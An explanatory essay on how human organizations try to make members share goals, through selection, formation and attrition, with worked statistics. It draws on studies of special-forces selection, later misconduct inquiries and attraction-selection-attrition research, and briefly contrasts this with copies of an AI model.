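# How human organizations made members share goals, and how copying an AI model differs

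## What it means for members of an organization to share goals

Goal homogeneity is the degree to which the members of a group want the same outcomes, whether or not they behave alike. Most organizations function with little of it. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes the basic problem of organization as getting cooperation from people whose objectives only partly agree. Employers usually handle this with wages, rules and supervisors. Religious orders, communist parties, special forces and some companies have gone further and tried to find people who already share the organization's goals, or to get members to adopt them.

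Sharing goals is different from having similar skills or personalities. Harrison and Klein (2007), in *What's the Difference?*, imagine teams of eight researchers studying how patients experience hospital treatment. In one team, half the members revere richly descriptive, interpretive research and the other half disparage it. Another team has a psychologist, an engineer, a linguist, a practising physician and four more specialists. Both teams are diverse, but the first is diverse in its opinions and the second in its expertise, and eight people with different expertise could all want the same thing from the project. Similarly, two equally careful and sociable people can work for opposite causes, so statistics on how similar a company's staff are in personality are only indirect evidence about their goals.

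Obedience can replace shared goals entirely. In the parts warehouses that Ouchi describes, foremen watch workers pick and pack orders, check each person's output at the end of the day and sometimes move people from one job to another. The workers accept that a foreman may do this within known limits, and they need not care about the company's aims. Ouchi thought this method clumsy but robust, because close supervision works even with a varied workforce and high turnover.

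Loyalty to comrades is harder to tell apart from a shared goal, because it can lead people to make the same sacrifices. Woodruff, in a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, separates social cohesion, which is how much members of a unit like and feel close to one another, from task cohesion, which is their shared commitment to a goal that takes their joint effort. *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation In Combat?* (MacCoun, Kier and Belkin, 2006) argues against the theory that social cohesion, rather than task cohesion, determines how well a unit performs. Whichever matters more for performance, a soldier who fights for the man next to him may be indifferent to the war. Civilian employers make a similar distinction. Some of the Silicon Valley start-up founders interviewed for *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) had hoped to bind staff through a family-like attachment to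 the firm. Others relied on interesting work, and expected loyalty to a project rather than to the company or to coworkers. A third group relied on pay.

### Why a member does what the organization asks

Ouchi and others took their vocabulary for this from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who began by distinguishing what people say from what they think. In the experiment reported in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (Kelman, 1953), seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that went against their own opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. Some pupils were strongly encouraged to support the message and promised an attractive reward for doing so, while others had a much freer choice. The pupils under pressure conformed more in their essays, but questionnaires before and after showed that the freer group had changed their minds more.

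Kelman came to think that two categories were too few, because zealous converts and people who had gone through "thought reform" seemed to hold new beliefs, but those beliefs depended heavily on outside support. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, therefore distinguished three processes. In compliance, a person accepts influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, the person accepts it to keep up a relationship that is part of their self-image, such as one with an admired teacher or a group. In internalization, the person accepts it because the conduct it calls for fits their own values.

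Suppose a charity that houses homeless families asks a member, Ruth, to telephone each newly housed family once a week. If Ruth merely complies, she calls only in the weeks when the coordinator reads the call log. If she identifies with the charity, she calls even when nobody reads the log, because that is what its people do and because she admires the coordinator who recruited her. She may stop calling when that coordinator resigns. If she has internalized the charity's purpose, she calls because she wants the families to keep their homes and thinks that calling helps her catch problems early. She keeps calling under the next coordinator, but if a family turns out to hate the telephone, she visits them instead, which in the log looks like a breach of the rule.

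Kelman (2006) notes in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* that internalized behaviour tends to be "more idiosyncratic, flexible, and complex" than the other kinds. A group whose members share a goal may therefore look less uniform than one whose members fear the coordinator, which matters for anyone trying to infer goals from behaviour.

The 1958 study tested the distinction. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Depending on the version, the speaker seemed powerful (able to control rewards), attractive, credible, or, in the control version, none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, one with only a reminder of the speaker, and one with neither. Students who had heard the powerful speaker expressed changed opinions only under surveillance.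 Those who had heard the attractive speaker did so when they had the speaker in mind, and those who had heard the credible speaker did so on all three questionnaires.

This is good evidence, though on a small scale, that the three processes can occur separately. Kelman built the model for a single persuasive message about a single opinion, whereas an order or a party influences its members for years. His idea of internalization is also narrow, since the persuader mostly changes what people believe about the means to ends they already value. Ouchi requires employees to believe that the organization's objectives are good in their own right, and goal homogeneity needs this broader sense. He doubted that training usually achieves this. He thought trainees typically come to identify with the trainer or the work group and pursue the objective in order to be like them, although identification may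 deepen into internalization over time. Ouchi offered this as a framework and did not support it with measurements.

### Selection, formation and attrition

An organization has three ways to raise agreement among its members. Selection is choosing who enters or stays, which changes the group without changing any person. Formation is training and practice meant to change what a member values, believes and habitually does. Attrition is the loss of candidates or members who quit, fail or are dismissed, though dismissal is also a form of selection. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll (2021) built a computer model of how organizations maintain their cultures through similar processes, which they call hiring, socialization and turnover. Entry and exit played a central role in the model and produced results that nobody would have seen by looking at socialization alone.

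For example, the housing charity's founders want to house as many families as possible, but some applicants would rather house a few families very well. Suppose six people apply and honestly answer a questionnaire that scores them from 1 (few families, excellent homes) to 7 (as many families as possible), and their scores range from 2 to 7. The average shows where the group stands. To measure the spread, Harrison and Klein recommend the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each member's score and the group's average. Zero means perfect agreement. The largest possible value on this scale is 3, when half the members score 1 and half score 7.

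| What happens | Scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six applicants join | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4.5 | 1.71 |
| Selection: only those at 5 or above join | 5, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 0.82 |
| Formation: all six join, and each moves halfway to 7 | 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7 | 5.75 | 0.85 |
| Attrition: all six join, and the two lowest leave | 2, 3 leave; 4, 5, 6, 7 stay | 5.5 | 1.12 |
| Attrition: all six join, and the two highest leave | 6, 7 leave; 2, 3, 4, 5 stay | 3.5 | 1.12 |
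| Attrition: all six join, and the middle two leave | 4, 5 leave; 2, 3, 6, 7 stay | 4.5 | 2.06 |

Selection and formation give almost the same figures here, although formation changed almost every member and selection changed none. Selection leaves the charity with three members instead of six, and Ouchi adds that an employer who wants rare people must search widely and pay them more. Formation keeps all six, but someone has to train them.

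Attrition is the least predictable of the three. The group moves towards the founders' aim when the two lowest scorers leave and away from it when the two highest leave, but the spread is the same in both cases. A low spread means only that members agree, and they can agree anywhere on the scale. If the moderates leave, two camps remain. Something like the loss of the highest scorers can happen in practice. Baron and colleagues followed more than 100 young technology firms between 1991 and 1995 and found that changing the founders' model of employment raised departures, apparently most among the longest-serving staff. They attributed this to "old guard disenchantment", which is a reasonable inference from who left, though turnover rates don't measure what the leavers wanted.

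The measure can mislead. Suppose a stirring talk moves everyone in the original six up by one point. Their real differences are as large as before, but the questionnaire stops at 7, so the member already at 7 cannot score higher and the measured spread falls from 1.71 to 1.49. Harrison and Klein warn of this distortion near either end of a scale. They also object to the common practice of dividing the standard deviation by the average, because a group would then seem to agree more merely because its average had risen.

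### What counts as evidence

All of this assumed honest answers. If the founders instead ask for a show of hands at the annual meeting, all six members may declare themselves a 7. The recorded average would be 7 and the spread zero, even though no one's goals have changed. When social or political pressure leads people to state a preference in public that differs from their private one, it is called preference falsification, and it makes public statements the weakest kind of evidence about goals.

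Kelman's three questionnaires suggest how to rank the other kinds of evidence. Evidence is better when the organization has less power to see, reward and punish the member, and better still when the member isn't thinking about the organization. An anonymous survey removes some of the surveillance if members believe it is anonymous, but people who fill it in at headquarters are still thinking about headquarters. A private diary is stronger evidence if its writer expected no superior to read it, though it can still record what the writer wished to feel. Conduct when nobody is watching is better than either, because the member has to give something up. An example is whether Ruth picks up the telephone when she is alone on a Friday evening with no log to fill in.

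Even unobserved good conduct is ambiguous when a member depends on keeping their place in the organization. Ouchi worries that people in company towns, and middle-aged employees with few other jobs to go to, face economic coercion to modify their values. Members' conduct is therefore often most informative when leaving becomes easier, for example because another employer is hiring or a penalty for leaving has lapsed. Members who stayed only because of the penalty can then go, but some of those who remain will be staying for the pay or for their friends, so it also helps to look at what the leavers do. A former member who goes on housing families at her own expense has plainly internalized some of the organization's goals.

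Checking on people also changes them. Ouchi thought that explicit monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy and tends to make them merely comply, without enthusiasm, so that they need even closer supervision. If he is right, an organization that constantly tests its members' convictions may weaken those convictions.

Survivorship bias can make shared experience look like the cause of members' agreement, because researchers usually study the people who remain. In the table, when the two lowest scorers leave, the average rises from 4.5 to 5.5. A visitor who arrives afterwards meets four fairly committed people and may well credit the charity's training, although those four already averaged 5.5 on the day they joined. Researchers can address this by measuring people at entry and following all of them, including those who leave. Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, partly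 did this by tracking the early careers of 171 new auditors in eight large American accounting firms and comparing their values with those of the firm. Studies can miss whole organizations in the same way. When Baron and colleagues wrote to 250 young companies in 1994, some had closed, moved away or been bought before the letter arrived. Groups that tried to make their members agree and fell apart are probably under-represented in what is known about the subject.

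### Agreement about ends and disagreement about means

Even if the charity succeeds completely and every member is an honest 7, members can still quarrel. One wants to buy run-down blocks and another wants to lease new flats, because they disagree about what repairs will cost. A surveyor's report might settle that dispute, but it wouldn't settle one between two members who wanted to house different numbers of families. A rough test is to ask each party what they would choose if the other side's facts were correct. If each would then make the other's choice, the dispute was about means.

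Definitions in the research literature sometimes mix goals with the means to them. Harrison and Klein quote one that counts a group as diverse in values when members differ over what its "real task, goal, target, or mission should be", although a task is often only a means to a mission. The distinction also matters when interpreting a change in behaviour. According to Kelman, people stop an internalized behaviour when they come to see a better way of serving the same values. Ruth may therefore stop making the telephone calls entirely after learning that they do not help, and still want exactly what she wanted before.

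Disputes over who should lead can be of either kind. Two members may each think they would be the better director, but be willing to step aside if shown otherwise. If each wants to be director whatever the effect on the families, their goals sound identical ("I lead") but cannot both be met. A goal that refers to its holder in this way is called agent-relative. Wanting to profit is also agent-relative. In Ouchi's description of markets, a firm that could pay everyone exactly what they contributed could hire anybody, since each person would only need to pursue his or her own profit. Ouchi counts such people as having internalized the firm's objective. By the definition of goal homogeneity, however, they share very little, because each wants a different person to get rich.

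Copies of a trained AI model have identical weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to an input, so they start out alike in a way that novices or recruits never have. Each running copy, or instance, then receives its own instructions and information. It is still an open question whether the copies pursue the same outcomes or only behave alike.

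## What special-forces selection courses select for

Special-forces units choose their members through courses that half or more of the candidates usually quit or fail. If selection and attrition can produce shared goals with little formation, the effect should appear here. The US Army picks soldiers to train for its Special Forces, the Green Berets, through a course called Special Forces Assessment and Selection (SFAS). Beal (2010), in *The Roles of Perseverance, Cognitive Ability, and Physical Fitness*, followed 824 candidates through it for the Army's research institute.

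### How the Army course works

Screening begins at the recruiting station, where soldiers report their score on the Army's general aptitude test and a recent fitness-test result. Both have to reach a minimum, though a soldier whose aptitude score is too low can ask for a waiver. Soldiers take the fitness test again when they arrive at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and anyone who fails has to come back another time.

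Candidates then take written tests of general intelligence, basic education and aptitude for learning languages. Beal's candidates also filled in a questionnaire about perseverance. The physical events come next. Beal withheld the details, but they included two timed marches with heavy packs (ruck marches), two runs and an obstacle course. Candidates also have to navigate across country on foot. The course lasts 19 or 20 days (Farina, Stein and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal changes in psychological, physiological, and nutritional measures and predictors of success*). Candidates can withdraw at any time, and some have to leave because of injury or illness.

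Candidates who finish the events go before a board of trainers and leaders. The board reviews a general statement of risk that combines each candidate's scores and performance, then decides whom to accept. Accepted soldiers must still complete the qualification course, which takes about two more years.

Beal's candidates attended four classes between November 2008 and February 2009. Excluding medical cases left 758 people, of whom 298 (39%) withdrew voluntarily, 110 (15%) were turned down by the board, and 350 (46%) were successful. Most of those who failed had therefore quit. By contrast, Nye, Beal and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System*, studied 1,216 candidates on an Army special operations selection course in 2012, and found that only 104 withdrew voluntarily, while the course removed 321 for failing to meet its standards.

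### What the attrition rates count

Published attrition rates are hard to compare because they cover different stages of selection. *Exclusive report*, from the special operations news site SOFREP, gives figures from a study by US Special Operations Command, which oversees the special operations units of all four services. For the 75th Ranger Regiment, an elite Army unit, *A Mixed Methods Study of Ranger Attrition* (Coombs, 2023) adds the losses from a preparatory phase. About half of the arrivals drop out in that phase, and about half of the rest drop out during the eight-week course, so roughly three-quarters drop out in total.

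| Course | Years | What the rate counts | Attrition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army Special Forces | 2008–2009 | Selection course, without medical cases | 54% | Beal |
| Army Special Forces, enlisted | 2012–2017 | Selection course | 64% | SOFREP |
| Army Special Forces, officers | 2012–2017 | Selection course | 51% | SOFREP |
| Navy SEALs | 2007–2017 | Basic and qualification training together | 73% | SOFREP |
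| Rangers, up to sergeant | Not given | Selection course | 53% | SOFREP |
| Rangers | Averages as of 2022 | Preparatory phase and selection course | About 75% | Coombs |
| Marine Raiders | Not given | Selection course | 46% | SOFREP |
| Air Force special tactics officers | Not given | Selection course | 79% | SOFREP |

The SEALs' attrition figure is higher than the Green Berets', but it covers two stages. The Green Berets' figure leaves out the Special Forces qualification course, which 35% of enlisted soldiers fail. If both Green Beret rates applied to the same intake, 23% would get through (0.36 × 0.65), and total attrition would be 77%, slightly higher than the SEALs'.

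The reasons candidates left matter more than how many left when judging whether selection made members' goals more alike. Psychologists at the Army's special warfare school interviewed everyone who withdrew from one SFAS class, and Beal reports that the vast majority of those without medical reasons said they were physically unprepared. Most also said they would return if they could, so most of this attrition removed people who still wanted to join Special Forces. A smaller number gave reasons related to goals. Some had decided against Special Forces or were unsure about staying in the Army, and some thought the instructors fell short of what a Special Forces soldier should be. Others mentioned child custody or the heat.

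A candidate who hopes to come back has a reason to blame his legs rather than a lack of commitment, so these interviews are weak evidence by themselves. Nye and colleagues offer some support for the interview accounts because their candidates answered a questionnaire before the course began. Those who later withdrew voluntarily had described themselves as less inclined to exercise vigorously than those who were selected.

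### Which qualities predict passing

Beal compared how well his measures accounted for who was selected, using Nagelkerke's R², which is only roughly a percentage of variance. The time on the first ruck march accounted for about 33%, a test of basic education for 14%, and the fitness test for 11%. The Grit Scale, a perseverance questionnaire, accounted for about 1%. A candidate one standard deviation faster than average on the first march had almost six times the average candidate's odds of selection. One standard deviation more grit was associated with 22% higher odds.

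The march figure is hard to interpret because more candidates quit during the first march than during any other event, so slow times partly reflect candidates giving up. Beal also suspected that perseverance matters more than the questionnaire showed, because about 15% of the successful soldiers had fitness and intelligence scores no better than those of some who quit. Even so, perseverance is a capacity to keep going that a person can apply to almost any goal.

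Later research also found that physical performance predicted success best. *Physical performance, demographic, psychological, and physiological predictors of success* (Farina and others, 2019) studied 800 soldiers and found that the most predictive measures included road-march times and land navigation. Farina and colleagues later followed 192 candidates through the two-year qualification course and found that those who had performed better physically at SFAS were more likely to graduate. Self-reported resilience was lower at the end of the two years than before selection, so the qualities people have on entry may not be permanent.

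The personality study by Nye and colleagues is more informative about values. Applicants tend to fake their answers on personality questionnaires, so this one made candidates choose between paired statements that sounded equally good. The researchers then correlated fifteen traits with selection, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Optimism had the highest correlation at 0.13, followed by physical conditioning at 0.11 and responsibility at 0.10. The tendency to comply with rules and respect authority had a correlation of −0.01.

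The candidates also started out unusually low on rule-following. They averaged −0.48, more than one standard deviation below the 0.11 average for general Army applicants, though the exact gap is uncertain because the two groups answered in different settings. Those selected also averaged −0.48. It seems that people who are less inclined to follow rules are more likely to volunteer, as attraction-selection-attrition theory would predict, and that the course neither favours them nor screens them out. A disposition to follow rules isn't a goal, but if the course strongly selected for respect for the laws of war, this trait would probably show at least some trace of it.

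Research on the Rangers deals more directly with goals. Coombs first modelled the results of 748 candidates from 2019 in *Modeling Attrition in a Military Selection Context* (2020). Scores for running, push-ups and sit-ups were the strongest predictors, though conscientious and sociable candidates also did better, and those more open to new experience did worse. For the 2023 study, Coombs used surveys that asked candidates on arrival why they wanted to join and what they hoped to achieve. Intrinsic motivation (wanting the work and the challenge for their own sake) and satisfaction on arrival best predicted who would get through the preparatory phase. In the candidates' written answers, the most important reason for joining was a wish to deploy or serve in combat, and the most important goal was to earn credibility in the Rangers.

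This is selection on what people want, at least if the candidates honestly answered a survey for the regiment that was assessing them. But the wants are agent-relative, because each candidate hopes that he himself will be deployed. They also leave open what the deployment should accomplish. A 2020 review published by US Special Operations Command had already blamed some of the force's misconduct on an appetite for combat.

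### Why harsh selection can leave goals varied

It is tempting to think that a course which rejects nine people in ten must leave a group of like-minded survivors. Suppose that each candidate has a goal score *G*, for how far they want what the organization wants, and a course score *X*. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, variance being the square of the standard deviation. If the correlation between them is *r*, then

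*G* = *rX* + *E*,

where *E* is everything about a person's goals that the course doesn't pick up. *E* is independent of *X* and has variance 1 − *r*².

The course admits only people whose *X* is above some cutoff. This shrinks the variance of *X* among those admitted from 1 to 1 − *k*, where *k* depends only on the proportion admitted. It does nothing to *E*. The variance of *G* among those admitted is therefore

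*r*²(1 − *k*) + (1 − *r*²) = 1 − *r*²*k*.

To find *k*, call the cutoff *c* and the average course score of those above it *m*. Then *k* = *m*(*m* − *c*), and the average goal score of those admitted rises by *rm*. If the top 10% pass, *c* is 1.28, *m* is 1.755 and *k* is about 0.83. Take *r* = 0.3, which is an illustrative value and not an estimate for any real course:

| Share admitted | *k* | Fall in the variance of goals | Rise in the average, in standard deviations |
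|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 6% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 7% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 8% | 0.80 |

Raising attrition from half to 99% hardly changes the spread of goal scores. Since *k* can never exceed 1, the fall in variance cannot exceed *r*², which is 9% here, however hard the course is. Attrition does raise the average goal score, and a rise of 0.53 is worth having, but about three in ten of the 10% who pass would still score below the average applicant. Finding a test more closely related to goals would therefore increase agreement more than making the course harder. If *r* were 0.9, admitting the same 10% would cut the variance by about two-thirds.

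The personality data suggest that 0.3 may be too high. Optimism, the trait most strongly related to selection in Nye and colleagues' study, had a correlation of 0.13 with the outcome. That understates the link somewhat, because the outcome had only two values, selected or not. The equivalent *r* in the formula is about 0.16. With 48% selected, the variance in optimism would fall by less than 2%, and the variance in rule-following would not fall at all.

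The model leaves out three things. Several weak tests can combine into a stronger one, and a combination of five traits in the same study reached 0.24. Candidates who leave because they no longer want the job are selecting themselves out directly by their goals, which the course score may not capture. An ordeal may also change the people who go through it, as defenders of harsh admission to monasteries have believed, but that would be formation rather than selection and would need its own evidence.

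### Misconduct by people who had passed

By December 2018, serious misconduct among people who had passed the courses was common enough to alarm General Tony Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command. This suggests that the courses did not reliably find people who shared their organizations' values. In an email quoted in Air Force Times' *The head of US special operations is putting out new guidance* (2018), Thomas wrote that a year of serious allegations pointed to "a disordered view of the team and the individual". *The Culture They Keep* (DeSon, 2020), by a military lawyer who advised special operations forces in Africa, takes this to mean that members put the team and themselves before ethical standards. On that reading, members shared a loyalty to the team, but it had displaced the purposes the team was supposed to serve.

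Thomas's successor, General Richard Clarke, ordered a larger review. A team spent a total of 55 weeks visiting units and interviewed about 2,000 people. In its January 2020 report, quoted in SOF News' *USSOCOM Report on SOF Culture and Ethics*, the team wrote that it "did not assess that USSOCOM has a systemic ethics problem", but it did conclude that a preoccupation with deploying and completing missions sometimes damaged leadership, discipline and accountability.

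Army Times' *Special operations has an entitlement problem* (2020) reports that the reviewers thought separating special operations candidates from other recruits, and giving them special facilities, might encourage a sense of entitlement. Trainees could become so absorbed in running fastest or doing the most pull-ups that instruction in military values was neglected. Their priorities were understandable, given what predicts passing. Clarke said that the force sometimes valued competence more than character. As an example, he described a specialist under his command whose character he doubted. The man's leaders insisted that he was too good in combat to leave behind, so Clarke let him deploy, and the man committed crimes.

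How much weight the denial deserves is debatable. A special operations general led the review team, and people have reasons to be cautious when their own command asks about its ethics. But interviewees did criticize their leaders, and that is more persuasive than praise would have been. The denial also depends heavily on what "systemic" means. Brigadier General Frank Donovan, one of the review's senior officers, said the issues weren't systemic but appeared in every component of the command. KSL's *Review finds heavy use of commando forces led to ethics slip* adds that earlier internal assessments had reached similar conclusions, as the review team acknowledged, and the problems had persisted.

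The Australian allegations are graver. In November 2020 the Australian Defence Force released its Inspector-General's report on the conduct of special forces in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2016. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, led the inquiry. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), it found credible information about 23 incidents in which 25 special-forces personnel were allegedly involved in unlawfully killing 39 people. According to JURIST's *Australia report into Afghanistan war crimes details murder of 39 civilians* (2020), Brereton reported a practice in which a patrol commander typically took a person under control and then directed a junior soldier to kill that person, as the soldier's first kill. Soldiers then placed weapons on bodies to make the dead look like legitimate targets.

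"Credible information" is a much lower standard than criminal proof, and the courts have decided little so far. Ben Roberts-Smith, a former Special Air Service (SAS) corporal and holder of the Victoria Cross, brought a defamation case over allegations that he had committed war crimes. In 2023 the judge found substantial truth in the allegations. The judge applied the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, according to Report's *Top Australian soldier charged with war crimes to remain in jail* (2026). Police arrested Roberts-Smith in April 2026. AP's *Decorated Australian veteran remains behind bars on Afghan war crime charges* (2026) lists two counts of war crime murder and three of aiding or abetting it. He was only the second Australian veteran of the campaign to face a war crime charge, according to the same article. He denied the killings again in an interview that October, according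 to The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026).

People have complained that the inquiry's interviewers pursued predetermined conclusions and asked leading questions to get the evidence they preferred, according to a summary from the Inspector-General's office (IGADF, 2026). The office was examining complaints about its own inquiry, so a criminal trial will probably test the evidence in individual cases better.

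### Whether deployment and leadership were to blame

Clarke and his reviewers blamed the trouble on constant deployment and absent leaders after selection, rather than on selection itself. Garamone (2020), in *Review finds no systemic ethical problems in Special Ops*, reports Clarke's view that nearly 20 years of conflict had unbalanced the culture. Units sent their best leaders and instructors away on operations, so junior members trained without them. Others copied members who had seen combat, whether their example was good or bad.

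Brereton's findings fit this account fairly well. The inquiry described how a subculture of elitism and lowered standards became normal over time, and how units inducted junior soldiers into it. *The importance of the Brereton report on our alleged war crimes*, an Australian commentary, quotes its conclusion that the crimes began, continued and stayed hidden at the level of patrol commanders, who were corporals and sergeants. If so, patrol commanders were shaping new members after selection, towards goals that the Australian military rejected. The inquiry found no evidence that higher commanders knew of the crimes or were recklessly indifferent to them. Still, the Department of Defence's *Afghanistan Inquiry Reform Plan* (2021) treated misconduct this serious as impossible without systemic organizational and cultural problems, which is close to the opposite of the American denial.

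Deployment may not explain everything. DeSon cites interviews in which operators said that people join because they want the most dangerous combat they can find, and infers that Congress may be wrong to blame an overstretched force. The successful Ranger candidates in Coombs's study wanted combat before they had served in the regiment. The American review found a "remarkable similarity" in cultural problems from entry-level trainees to the most elite counterterrorism units, according to a press article reposted on RallyPoint as *Elite U.S. Forces Critique Themselves*. The most heavily selected units apparently had the same kinds of problem as everyone else. Deployment with special forces can't have directly shaped trainees who had yet to join a unit, although they could have picked up the culture from instructors who had deployed.

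The reply is probably right that selection did not cause most of the misconduct. To confirm this, researchers would need to compare candidates' entry scores with their later disciplinary records. Nye and colleagues noted that the same questionnaire predicts disciplinary incidents in the wider Army, and thought it might do so in special operations. It would also help to compare misconduct before and after a change in deployments. *After War Zone Scandals, Special Operators Are Curbing Deployments* (2021) reports that the American command has since cut them significantly.

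But even if that reply is right, passing the course had not secured the goals that mattered. If absent leaders and a bad sergeant can lead members to pursue goals that their country forbids, either those members had never internalized its values or the values did not survive the pressure. Not every member pursued such goals. ADM, an Australian defence magazine, reports that the Brereton inquiry grew out of interviews by the sociologist Samantha Crompvoets, in which men wanted to tell her about war crimes by select groups of soldiers within the special-forces units. The interviewees who belonged to these units had passed the same sort of selection as the men they were accusing.

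## How hiring, training and departures make company staff alike

People choose which companies to apply to, managers choose whom to hire, and staff who dislike a place tend to leave. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the American psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that these choices make the members of an organization steadily more alike, whether or not anyone intends it. Researchers call his account attraction-selection-attrition theory.

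### From a founder's goals to a staff of similar people

Schneider's account begins with a founder who sets up an organization to pursue certain goals. Suppose Marta starts a firm to make walking boots that last thirty years, and is content for it to grow slowly. She pays experienced bootmakers well, spends almost nothing on advertising and turns down orders that would mean rushing. In the first step, attraction, outsiders guess from what they can see whether they would suit the firm, so a salesman who loves closing deals never applies. In the second, selection, Marta hires from those who do apply and prefers the candidate who asks about the stitching. In the third, attrition, a recruit who keeps proposing a cheaper range and loses every argument leaves after a year for a bigger company. The people who remain shape how the firm looks to outsiders and interview the next applicants, so the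 cycle starts again with a narrower group, although none of its members has changed.

Schneider started from the founder's goals, but he expected convergence in the kind of person who works in the organization, including their personality, attitudes and values. A patient bootmaker who just wants a quiet job would get through all three steps as easily as one who wants the boots to last.

There is some evidence for the separate steps. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a study of European managers, reports that Giberson, Resick and Dickson (2005) found signs that staff resembled their chief executive in personality. Rivera's *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012) found that elite professional service firms looked for candidates who were competent and also culturally similar to existing staff, with similar tastes, experiences, leisure pursuits and ways of presenting themselves.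 Interviewers who select for these similarities will get staff who share them, but they learn little about what those people want the firm to achieve.

Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe organizations as pulled towards both similarity and diversity, since employers also have legal, social and economic reasons to hire a varied workforce. Schneider didn't want the cycle to continue unchecked, because he thought a very uniform organization might stop innovating.

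### Why firms can differ from each other and still be mixed inside

Most tests of the theory have compared firms with one another, which is a poor way to measure how similar the people within each firm are. Suppose four firms each have four managers, and a questionnaire scores each manager from 1 (cautious) to 7 (adventurous).

| Firm | Scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 3.5 | 1.80 |
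| Birch | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 4.5 | 1.80 |
| Cedar | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 0.71 |
| Damson | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 0.71 |

Birch's managers are on average one point more adventurous than Alder's. If each firm had 400 managers in the same proportions, a standard test would find this difference highly significant. But the standard deviation for all eight managers from Alder and Birch together is 1.87, so each firm is nearly as mixed as the two combined. Only 7% of the variance lies between them. Managers within Cedar and within Damson are much more alike, but a researcher who compared only the two firms' averages would find no sign of Schneider's cycle.

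*Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) criticizes much of the earlier research for relying on multivariate analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ in their averages on several measures at once. If the firms differ enough from each other, the test appears to support Schneider no matter how varied each firm's staff are.

A more direct approach is to ask how far the members of one group agree. A common statistic for this is

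*r*<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − *s*²/*σ*²,

where *s*² is the variance of the scores in the group and *σ*² is the variance that would result if everyone answered at random, with every answer equally likely. On a seven-point scale *σ*² is 4. Perfect agreement gives 1, and answers as scattered as random ones give 0. To estimate *s*² from a small group, researchers add up the squared distances from the average and divide by one less than the number of members. For Alder this gives 4.33, slightly worse than random, which researchers would normally record as an *r*<sub>wg</sub> of 0. For Cedar *s*² is 0.67 and *r*<sub>wg</sub> is 0.83. By custom, 0.7 or more counts as agreement.

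### How alike the managers of one company are

In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998) reported the first large test of the theory, on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations. The managers had filled in the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire with four scales (extraversion–introversion, sensing–intuition, thinking–feeling and judging–perceiving). Managers' personalities differed significantly between organizations, even after the researchers accounted for industry.

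*Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* reports that this effect explains 24% of the variance, or 16% after allowing for industry. Taken at face value, the 24% figure means that about three-quarters of the variation is among managers who work for the same organization. The effect on any single scale may also have been much smaller, because the figure covers four scales together. If it was calculated in the usual way for such a test, an effect of just under 7% on each of four unrelated scales would produce it (1 − 0.934⁴ = 0.24).

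The European researchers then repeated the comparison with 2,745 managers from 165 organizations in 30 countries, using a statistical model that separated the contributions of individuals, organizations, industries and countries. Depending on the scale, organizations accounted for 0.3% to 4.1% of the variance, and differences between individuals accounted for 93% to 97%.

They also measured agreement within each organization. Their headline result, agreement of 10–39%, is easy to misread as the degree to which colleagues agreed. It is actually the share of organizations in which agreement was statistically significant, using the average distance of managers from their organization's mean. The shares based on *r*<sub>wg</sub> are similar:

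| Scale | Average *r*<sub>wg</sub> within organizations | *r*<sub>wg</sub> for all 2,745 managers together | Organizations with significant agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing–intuition | 0.57 | 0.52 | 34% |
| Extraversion–introversion | 0.37 | 0.32 | 11% |
| Thinking–feeling | 0.66 | 0.60 | 41% |
| Judging–perceiving | 0.39 | 0.32 | 13% |

The third column is derived from the study's published standard deviations, assuming that random answers on its −30 to 30 scales have a variance of 300, and doesn't appear in the study itself. It makes the result look even weaker. Agreement on thinking–feeling averages 0.66 among colleagues, but it is already 0.60 among managers from all over Europe treated as a single group. Most of the agreement among colleagues therefore comes from managers in general clustering on the same part of the scale, and sharing an employer adds very little.

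The percentages in the last column are less reliable than they look, because roughly half the organizations supplied fewer than five managers, and groups that small rarely show significant agreement even when it exists. The same problem affects the researchers' conclusion that managers agree more within countries than within organizations. They found significant agreement in more than half the countries, but the average *r*<sub>wg</sub> within countries (between 0.35 and 0.63) was about the same as within organizations. The average country in the sample had about 90 managers and the average organization had 17, so group size probably explains most of the difference in how often agreement was significant. The shares of variance are better evidence because they don't depend on significance in each group. They suggest that people who work for the same company differ almost as much in personality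 as people who don't.

### Whether staff become more alike over time

Schneider's theory describes a process, so comparing many firms at a single point in time can't fully test it. In *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, Denton (1999) studied 87 store managers, all women, at a single bookselling chain and compared the spread of their Myers-Briggs scores according to how long they had worked there. If misfits gradually leave, the longest-serving managers should be the most alike.

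| Scale | Variance, under 1.5 years | Variance, 1.5 to 5 years | Variance, over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging–perceiving | 884 | 651 | 432 |
| Sensing–intuition | 710 | 565 | 533 |
| Thinking–feeling | 584 | 506 | 385 |
| Extraversion–introversion | 499 | 515 | 808 |

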